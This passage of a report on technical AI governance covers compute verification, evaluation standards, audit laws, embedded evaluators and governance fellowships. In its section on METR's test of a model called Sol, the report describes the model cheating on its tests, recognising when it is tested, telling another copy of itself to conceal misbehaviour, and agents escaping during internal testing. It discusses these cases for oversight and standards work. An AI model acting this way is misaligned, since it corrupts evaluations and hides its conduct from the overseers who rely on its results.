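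### Controlling what leaves the chips

A verifier could also accept that some hidden work may happen and try to make it useless. Cankaya and colleagues, several of whom have fellowship or governance-lab affiliations, designed a gateway for all the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It hashes everything that passes through, so the operator must later be able to explain any of it. It also rewrites the parts of each message where someone could hide information, and evens out the timing, since pauses can carry a code. Passive optical splitters let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

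The gateway exists only as a design. Its inventors think a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The gateway would not stop anyone from training a secret model inside the building, and it relies on guards to keep people from carrying the results out on a disk.

Bandwidth limits apply the same idea within a data centre. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One lets a fixed group of chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The other allows any grouping but caps the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth.

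A rough calculation shows why the fixed group might work. Suppose each group's outside link carries one gigabit per second. An update for a model with 4×10^11 parameters is 800 gigabytes and would take 107 minutes to send. Answers to customers are far smaller. Even at 200 bytes per token, roughly what Cankaya and colleagues assume for streamed replies, the link could carry about 600,000 tokens a second. The group can therefore serve the public but can hardly join a larger training run. Because this follows from the link's speed, nobody has to read the traffic to check it.

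An operator could get around the limit by adding a cable, so inspectors have to check the wiring. The limit also becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. If they could compress each update a hundredfold, the 107 minutes would fall to about one. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts only modest, near-term benefits. MIRI's list of projects for fellows includes working out the security assumptions and the details. Joshua Obayomi's ERA project on distributed reinforcement learning is relevant to how long the limits would remain useful.

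Inference also moves large amounts of data. While answering a question, a model keeps intermediate results for all the text so far, called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the text for every new token. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 50 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Operators often move it to cheaper memory when a user pauses. Harper Gibbs, an electrical engineering undergraduate, spent his 2026 ERA fellowship on verifying this "offloading". This is presumably difficult because 50 gigabytes leaving a chip could be somebody's conversation or part of a model, and a verifier needs to tell which without reading the data.

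### Asking the chip itself

In hardware attestation, the manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that a genuine chip started with that software, unless someone has extracted the key. Trusted software could then sign statements about the work the chip does. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a developer might one day use such statements to prove that it ran a certain safety test, or that a training run stayed below a threshold, without revealing the weights or the data. The paper concludes that AI chips need more research and development before regulators could rely on this.

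Attestation is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or around a chip that reports on or limits its use. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious kind in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules if the parties agree. They concede that early versions may have to be less secure and support only simpler rules.

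Wasil and colleagues found a modest precedent in graphics chips that Nvidia sold from 2021, which slowed down when their firmware and drivers detected cryptocurrency mining. The precedent is not encouraging, because Nvidia soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of the models.

Fellows can work on attestation with Lucid Computing, a company that runs a stream at MATS. They might design a way to show which model ran on which hardware, or attack the protected parts of a chip to find out what someone with physical access can do. Another project tries to prove where a chip is. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. An operator who delays the answer only makes the chip look more distant.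 The proof fails if someone has copied the chip's key into another machine. Lucid sells verifiable computing, so it has an interest in concluding that attestation works, but it also asks fellows to try to break it.

Baker's stream has offered a narrower problem. Suppose a verifier trusts the system software on a cluster but not the person training a model on it. Can the software confirm that the model's weights are at the memory location the user claims? If it can't, the verifier might hash or test a decoy while the real model is stored elsewhere. Working on this problem requires detailed knowledge of operating systems and GPU memory management, which few policy researchers have.

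### Whether existing chips are secure enough

Many people in the field assume that today's chips are too insecure for one state to verify another's claims remotely. Baker and colleagues hold a similar view. They think on-chip features could eventually give the clearest picture of what chips do, but they list severe unsolved problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. They also think some existing chips may need replacing. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check whether a chip was sabotaged during design or manufacture. The survey found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent, and owners can't patch such flaws afterwards.

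Brewer and Barnett are less sure that new chips are needed. They want a fellow to investigate whether existing chips with some extra protection, such as video surveillance, might be good enough. If they are, governments could begin checking soon. Otherwise, an agreement may have to wait years for new chips.

The two views conflict less once one considers who might attack the chip. Cameras and seals defend well against an operator who wants to open a server and extract a key, and they could make existing chips adequate for a company that reports to its own regulator. But they don't protect against a flaw that the designer put in the chip. China would have to trust that an American company had not added one at its government's request. Between hostile states, the pessimists have the better argument, at least for methods that depend on what the chip reports about itself.

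External sensors and network taps avoid part of the problem because they don't rely on the chip to report accurately, and some would work with chips already in use. But Baker and colleagues expect opponents to get around these as well until there is much more research. The 2026 experiments don't refute this. Kimpson, for example, did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

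### What arms control adds

Arms-control inspectors have long worked with partial access. New START, the nuclear treaty between the US and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year and set strict rules about what inspectors could count. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Server cabinets could carry similar seals long before anyone perfects a secure chip.

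Nuclear safeguards also offer a model for handling alarms. Kimpson's monitor can show that a chip did something undeclared, but not that it trained a model. When the chip ran harmless undeclared jobs, the alarm was on almost all the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues add that a party's refusal to cooperate can itself count as a violation. An AI agreement would need written procedures for investigating alarms and dealing with refusals, and drafting them is work for lawyers and diplomats.

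Inspectors can check a warhead by comparing it with a template, a reference item that both sides accept as real. Proving that the template is authentic is the hard part, and Kimpson's contaminated recordings present the same difficulty.

Inspections also end when a government withdraws its consent, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Intelligence services and whistleblowers don't depend on consent in the same way. Baker and colleagues list them as two of six layers of verification, along with interviews, network taps, physical sensors, and on-chip security features such as attestation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

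MIRI's list includes a project for someone with a background in history. The project is to work out which confidence-building measures from past treaties could help distrustful countries cooperate on a halt before the technical methods are ready.

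## Turning model evaluations into standards and audits

A verifier can prove that a company ran a particular safety test on a particular model and still learn very little about the model, because the test may have been too easy. The alignment track teaches people to design and run good tests, and the hybrid track covers how to make the results usable in a rule. This requires an evaluation standard, which is an agreed written procedure for running, scoring and reporting an evaluation so that a regulator who didn't observe it can rely on the results. An audit checks whether a company followed the standard or, where there is none, whether it kept its own promises.

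### From a harm to a rule

A government worried that AI will help criminals break into hospital networks has to start by defining the harm. Legislators usually do this by describing an outcome. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Some harms are hard to define. Ari Deller, a philosophy PhD student in ERA's governance stream in summer 2026, spent his fellowship on what "harmful manipulation" should mean.

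Testers can't test directly for a harm such as 50 injuries, so they need a substitute task, such as breaking into a practice network with known weaknesses. The practice network may be easier to break into than a hospital's because no staff are watching for intruders, or harder because there is no careless employee to let the attacker in. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested.

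Then the testers have to decide how hard to try to draw out the ability. They can give the model better tools, remove its habit of refusing, or simply let it try again. Suppose a model gets into the practice network on 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

chance of getting in at least once. A pass mark therefore means little without a number of attempts, which should reflect what a real attacker can afford.

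Uncertainty matters most when the model looks safe. If it fails all 30 attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed. After 300 straight failures, the upper limit falls to about 1%, and the attacker's chance to about 40%. These estimates assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is pessimistic if the model keeps failing for the same reason. A standard that required only the observed success rate would let a company that ran 30 attempts and one that ran 300 both report 0%.

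The standard must also specify who may inspect the records, since a regulator can't tell from a score whether the test was run badly. Finally, it must specify what happens when a model fails. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four schemes in which a developer stops work after a failure. A developer could pause voluntarily under public pressure or under an agreement with other developers, several developers could share an auditor and all pause when any of their models fails, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. In practice, many companies have written frontier safety policies, which Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes as conditional red lines. Each company sets its own red lines, which require it to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability.

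### One model, three results

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and published the results on 26 June. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. The testers run the model on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to its success rate, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

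Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts such runs:

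| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, which puts the model's horizon below 20 hours. Counting it as success gives 80% and a horizon well above 20 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gives four successes out of six, or 67%. But discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

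Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. METR's usual method would put Sol below the line, though the top of the interval just touches it. Discarding the cheating runs would put it above the line, though the interval starts at 13 hours. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that Sol is exempt, and a worried official could use the same transcripts to argue that it needs the safeguards.

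Whoever drafted that law's testing standard would have to choose how to treat cheating. The choice depends on which of three harms the standard addresses, so one number can't serve for all of them. If the worry is that AI will take over AI research, cheating should probably count as failure, because a faked result doesn't advance research. If the worry is hacking, a model that breaks into the scoring system has demonstrated the skill in question. If the worry is loss of control, the rate of cheating may be more informative than the time horizon.

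The standard would also have to specify the prompts. METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a developer who could choose the wording could change the score. The standard would need a procedure for detecting cheating, because undetected cheating would count as honest success. It would have to name the model version, since METR had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with safeguards removed. It would also have to specify whether the best estimate or the top of the interval determines the result, and what happens when an estimate exceeds the range the tasks can measure, as the 270-hour estimate did.

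An unusable test result needs its own outcome, separate from pass and fail. Counting it as a pass would benefit a developer whose model spoils the test, while counting it as a fail could delay a developer for months because somebody else wrote a poor test. A sensible rule might keep the stricter safeguards in place for a limited period while the developer pays for a second test.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, put the model below even the lower "High" level. METR based its judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This seems reasonable as expert opinion, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so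 much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. But "not far beyond the best existing models" is a poor legal test, because each release of a more dangerous model makes it easier to meet.

The terms of access were also too weak for a regulator. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

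### Models that recognise a test

During the evaluation, Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a task where success would bring restrictions. Either behavior would make a good result much less reassuring.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them, so METR thought worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to hide them. This makes it harder to set a pass mark, because a better score could mean that a model is safer or that it hides its faults better.

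A standard can reduce the problem but not solve it. It could require developers to let testers read the model's reasoning, and require testers to report how often that reasoning mentions a test. Testers could also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Reading the reasoning works only as long as developers don't train models to make it look innocent, and a model may recognise a test without writing this down. In 2026, Nicholas Grabar spent his fellowship in ERA's technical safety stream looking for signs of such recognition in a model's internal states. Standards writers will depend on results like his, but they don't have to be able to produce them.

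Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. Serious risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it gains if people accept this argument. The Hugging Face incident still supports the argument, since the agents escaped during internal testing.

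### Laws that call for auditors

By December 2026, several rules needed people who could do this work:

| Rule | Who it affects | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | Criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable, and decisions based on them | Already in use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A yearly independent audit | From January 2028 |
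| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | Proof of expertise and independence | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting a covered AI audit | Registration with the state | From January 2029 |

Companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 4, a company has to explain what criteria it will use to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and then decide accordingly. The company writes these criteria itself. Prakriti Bandhan, a lawyer in ERA's technical governance stream, worked in 2026 on guidance about what they should contain. A criterion such as "We accept the risk if the model gives attackers no significant help" commits a company to almost nothing, whereas an outsider could check one that named a task, a number of attempts and the highest success rate the company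 would accept. It takes legal training to know what a regulator can demand under the code, and some knowledge of statistics to see that 30 attempts are too few.

SB 315 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California already uses. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on a particular result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

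The audit checks compliance with the Act, mainly whether the company wrote, published and followed a safety framework. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, in that Illinois can demand disclosure but can't judge which models are good or bad. Two companies could therefore pass with very different tests. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. The fine gives companies a mild incentive to follow their frameworks, and perhaps also to write vague ones that are hard to break.

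Auditors may struggle to do more than read documents. SB 315 gives them access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, but lets the developer forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Re-scoring thousands of test transcripts under those conditions would be slow. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover company accounts much more thoroughly than cheating by AI models.

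One definition in SB 315 shows how much drafting matters. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If that happened during an ordinary coding test, the exception presumably wouldn't apply, and someone would have to judge whether the risk had materially increased, which the Act gives no method for doing.

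California has focused on auditors. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. No developer has to hire one of these organizations, and in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. The state must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, which gives people with hybrid training an obvious way to contribute.

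CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which creates a public register of AI auditors and lets people report misconduct by them. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, which could matter a good deal in a small field where the companies they audit are among the most attractive employers. It is less clear who must register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a measurement like METR's, which tests a model's abilities, may not qualify.

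### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to outside evaluation sooner than the laws require. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an outside auditor or evaluator.

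Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team began to receive this access in October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the assessors don't get employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention the pledge.

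Without a standard for embedding evaluators, each company decides what embedding means. More than 100 researchers and practitioners proposed a minimum standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose what access they had, and have no other significant commercial business with the company. They also want companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

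Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, seems to fail that last condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Illinois might still accept such an auditor, because SB 315 forbids a financial interest "in the other party", and selling services together isn't clearly such an interest. The open letter is rightly stricter than the law here, because an evaluator with a large contract to lose has a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the findings.

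Money is also a problem for nonprofit evaluators. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. Few nonprofits could easily cover that amount once, and even fewer could cover it for every incident.

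Evaluators also need a developer's staff to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a standard for embedding evaluators should specify what employees may tell them, so that employees don't have to risk their jobs by guessing.

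Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around specific safety claims, which the developer makes and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. For example, a company might claim that it monitors every internal test in which agents can run code. An evaluator could look for an unmonitored test, and would have found one at OpenAI in July 2026. A developer can avoid making the claims it is least sure of, but a standard could partly prevent this by listing the claims that every developer must make.

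### The MATS stream

MATS offered a stream in its autumn 2026 programme on "AI auditing, evaluation standards, and governance". The stream's description contains little beyond that phrase, but the track it belongs to gives a better idea of the work. MATS expects fellows in that track to produce something concrete, such as a technical specification or a policy memo, for government institutes, regulators, standards bodies and companies' governance teams. Fellows in another of the track's streams work more closely on testing, writing papers on how to evaluate and reduce dangerous capabilities, with a focus on what AI companies can act on.

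The programme ran from 28 September to 4 December, while Anthropic and OpenAI were settling their terms with evaluators. Ten weeks is probably enough to write a usable rule for one part of an existing test, though it is too short to build a new set of tests. A fellow could take published transcripts, have several people mark the cheating independently, measure how often they disagree, and draft a definition that reduces the disagreement. The fellow would need to know enough about code to recognise an exploit and enough about law to know which words a company would contest.

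### Whether it is too early

Many evaluators think their science is immature, which suggests that writing it into law now would be a mistake. Anka Reuel, who led the survey that defined technical AI governance, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Testing a system that uses tools, or several agents together, adds more sources of variation.

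A bad test does more damage once a rule requires it. Developers will train their models on similar tasks, so scores will change even if the danger doesn't. Companies that have passed will defend the test, and so will auditors who have built a business around it. Models will also become too capable for the test to measure well. If a law had adopted METR's time horizon in 2025, by June 2026 it would have relied on a measurement that METR no longer trusted for the newest models.

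Waiting is a problem because companies keep making decisions in the meantime. OpenAI published its system card for Sol two weeks after METR said it had no robust measurement. Illinois will require audits from 2028 even if no one has agreed on how to do them. Auditors with no shared method will tend to use whatever their clients prefer.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Reporting rules go out of date slowly. How many attempts the testers made, how they treated cheating, how wide the confidence interval was and what the developer refused to show them will be useful to know for years. METR published most of this for Sol, which is why outsiders can debate the result. A regulator could require the same of everyone now. Pass marks go out of date much faster, so any that a regulator sets today should have an expiry date.

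California's legislature seems to have reached a similar view, or at least a similar compromise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The final law drops the commission and both levels of standards. It sets criteria for the evaluators, which the state must review regularly.

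Reporting alone doesn't stop a dangerous model. According to The Decoder, Amodei wants compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government agency able to block a model that fails. He compares this to aircraft inspection, but aviation regulators have decades of flights and crashes to learn from, while an AI agency would have to set its first pass marks with very little evidence. It would still need them, because decisions to block models without stated criteria would be unpredictable and easy to challenge in court.

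For irreversible harms, a crude provisional pass mark is better than none, provided the regulator decides in advance what happens when it expires. If the mark simply lapses, a company can wait for the expiry date and then release its model. If it stays in force until people agree on a better one, it may last for decades. The regulator could instead require a written judgement from an independent evaluator for each new model until it sets a new mark. This would be slow and expensive, but it would give companies a reason to help write the next test.

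## How programmes select, teach and place people

The cloud engineer who wants to catch unreported training runs would have to apply several months before starting. For fellowships that begin in January 2027, GovAI stopped taking applications on 12 July 2026 and MATS on 6 September. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, candidates hear in October. MATS makes no offers until November, so she might have to answer GovAI before hearing from MATS.

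The table gives the winter 2027 terms at MATS, ERA and GovAI, and the terms that Brewer and Barnett announced for MIRI's 2026 fellowship.

| | MATS | ERA | MIRI | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 months |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | £10,000 in total, plus meals in working hours | $1,200 a week | £12,000 in total, plus weekday lunches |
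| Place | Berkeley or London | Cambridge, England | Remote, with a first week in Berkeley | London |
| Selection | Written application and reasoning test; applications to streams; mentors' interviews or work tests | Short essays; two interviews; references | Application form taking 45 to 60 minutes | Written application; reasoning test; paid work test; interview and references |
| Mentor's role | Chooses the fellow; meets at least an hour a week | Joins after admission; calls for an hour a week | MIRI's team guides the project | Supervisor helps settle the project |
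| Expected output | Research plan, symposium presentation and whatever the stream requires | Symposium presentation and a written output | A project from MIRI's list, or a related one | Report, article, op-ed or blog post |
| Afterwards | 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month for most who apply | Six months or more for top fellows | Possible full-time job at MIRI | Help with finding the next job |

MATS has the most generous package of the four, with $19,200 for twelve weeks plus free housing. ERA and GovAI each pay about £1,000 a week, and ERA's fellows pay their rent out of that. An engineer with six years' experience would probably take a pay cut at any of the four, and ERA expects people with jobs to take leave.

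MATS also pays for compute, allowing $16,000 a month for technical work. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, that is enough to run about 11 of them continuously, which is plenty for training a classifier to recognise different workloads. But fellows can't physically access rented chips, so anyone who wants to clamp a probe around a power cable needs a mentor with hardware.

Visa requirements limit which programmes some people can join. ERA sponsors visas, GovAI can sponsor three-month visas, and MATS supports J-1 visas for Berkeley but offers no help for London. MIRI sponsors none, which matters less because most of its fellowship is remote.

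### Getting in

Figures for technical governance alone are rare, but MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives some from summer 2026, when MATS still had a track with that name.

| Track chosen | Applied | Reached the mentors' stage | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place | Share offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
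| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |

The rows overlap because applicants could choose several tracks. With the Theory track included, the offers add up to 186, but only 126 people received one. Some of the 20 people who chose Technical Governance and got into MATS may therefore have joined an alignment stream.

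Language models did much of the early sorting, screening out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and then scoring the rest against written criteria. Applicants may not use a language model to write their answers unless a particular test allows it.

On the Empirical track, the score depended on research skills, coding, mathematics and soft skills. For technical governance, analytical communication replaced coding and mathematics, as MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains. MATS also rated how relevant each applicant's research experience was to both policy and technical work. Mentors ranked none of the 91 policy and governance applicants with low marks for research skills, so good writing alone didn't get anyone in.

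When a technical governance applicant whom a mentor ranked is paired with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This overstates how well the score predicts mentors' choices, because low scores kept people from reaching a mentor at all. For the Empirical track's score, MATS (2026) reports equivalent figures of 82% across all applicants and 68% among those who reached the mentors' stage. A writing test that 82 policy and governance applicants took did little better than chance, though the sample is too small to show whether the test works.

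Applications are also a poor guide to how well fellows do once they arrive. In three earlier cohorts, they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A coding test that predicted admission well was almost unrelated to those ratings. It may still be useful, since mentors only rated people who got in, most of whom had presumably done well on it. But a rejection is fairly weak evidence about someone's ability, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before.

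The references that helped most came from people at AI safety organisations. This may be because applicants with such references had already done relevant work. It still puts the chip designers and lawyers the hybrid track needs at a disadvantage, because few of them have worked with anyone in AI safety. The cloud engineer's references, for example, would come from cloud companies.

ERA relies more on interviews, which it gives to about the top 20% of applicants. It then holds a second, shorter interview with those it likes best and contacts their references. It says it cares most about how candidates reason and whether they acknowledge what they don't know.

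ERA admits fellows first and helps them work out a project, and then a research manager picks a mentor. Fellows can suggest mentors, but ERA doesn't promise a particular one. At MATS, by contrast, applicants rank streams and mentors rank applicants. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 37% of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026 joined their first choice, and 61% joined one of their top three. MATS therefore suits someone who wants to work with a particular mentor, while ERA or GovAI is better for someone whose idea doesn't fit an existing stream.

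### Learning from a project

Fellows learn mostly by doing a project while someone more experienced criticises it. At MATS they work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks. Mentors must give them at least one hour a week, which is 2.5% of that time. Most fellows also see a research manager weekly, and they spend the rest of their time working alone or with colleagues.

Some mentors give much more time. Fellows in the MATS stream on physical signals from data-centre hardware work alongside a mentor for two to four hours a week and also get an hour's check-in. Before they start, they have to agree on a problem, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Their mentors encourage them to drop a failing project quickly and move to a backup. Mauricio Baker offers about an hour a week on verification, shared by the whole team if it's a team project, plus detailed comments on drafts. MATS says his fellows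 aim to publish a preprint by default. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine each see a fellow for half an hour a week, and MATS says they expect something in writing every week.

GovAI's fellows spend two weeks exploring AI governance before they settle on a question, which gives newcomers time to find out what others have already tried. MIRI's fellows have only one week to choose a question. That leaves more of the eight weeks for work on it, but assumes that fellows already know the subject. Brewer and Barnett ask for existing experience in research or policy.

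The programmes also include some ordinary teaching. GovAI runs weekly seminars on the subject and workshops on skills. ERA's eight-week programme in 2025 had more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops. That is five or six events a week, which is a lot to fit around a research project.

A project teaches one topic thoroughly. Someone who spends twelve weeks using power draw to distinguish AI training from inference will learn signal processing, statistics and how to write a paper, but could finish without knowing how an export licence works or how many attempts a safety test needs.

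### What short courses add, and what is missing

A short course can teach some of the background. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* is free and takes about 40 hours. It has six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises, then a two-hour small-group discussion led by someone who works in AI governance. It covers the policies and institutions that shape advanced AI, with many examples from the US and some from the UK, the EU and China.

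Those discussions add up to 12 hours, the same as the minimum mentoring at MATS, though the student shares them with a group. The course is open to people with no technical training, so it can't go far into chips or statistics. It would suit the cloud engineer, who already knows how data centres work but has never studied how regulators work. A lawyer would get less from it, because she mainly needs to learn the engineering.

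None of the four fellowships advertises a common course in technical AI governance that teaches every fellow compute estimates, verification methods and evaluation standards. Mentors and outside speakers probably cover parts of this, but what a fellow hears depends on her stream and the year. A programme could teach the basics of all three subjects in a week. Those basics, such as the arithmetic of a training run, how sampling catches a false log and what a confidence interval means, change slowly. Material on regulation could date faster, since a single American rule in November 2026 changed what counts as a controlled use of chips.

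The more serious gap is practical knowledge of government. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and the main weakness they saw in candidates for governance jobs was that many technically strong people didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how policy gets made. Much of this is hard to learn from books. Employers recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, which they thought far more useful than a policy project done in isolation.

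The fellowships mostly offer isolated projects. None of the four includes a placement in a government office as standard, although some MATS mentors take fellows to meet policymakers, and ERA has held an event at the House of Lords. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical research, so its finding is tentative, but it fits the work described so far. For example, an engineer who doesn't know who would enforce a reporting rule may design one that nobody can enforce.

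### Where fellows go

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of the more than 200 people ERA has supported. Three are at the UK AI Security Institute, two at RAND and one at MIRI, all of which hire for hybrid work. Tom Reed, one of the two ERA fellows behind the 2024 paper on verification methods, is at the UK institute. The other, Jack Miller, is listed under Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies.

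ERA chose which former fellows to list, though, and doesn't give their streams. The list is also partly out of date. It puts Claire Dennis at GovAI, but her profile on the same page says she now works at Microsoft. It leaves out more than 170 former fellows, some of whom surely work in the field too, so it can't show how often the fellowship leads to a job.

A fellow's stream doesn't determine their career. Cath Ge-Wang, a mathematics undergraduate, spent summer 2026 in ERA's technical safety stream, and ERA says she will go on to work on verification protocols at MIRI. A count of graduates from technical AI governance streams would not include her.

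In January 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. Its current figure, for people who finished before 2026, is 75%. The figure may have fallen only because it now includes more recent graduates. If MATS counts people on its own paid extension, part of the figure reflects its funding rather than demand from employers. Both figures cover all tracks, and most fellows do technical alignment research, so they provide little evidence of outcomes for the hybrid track.

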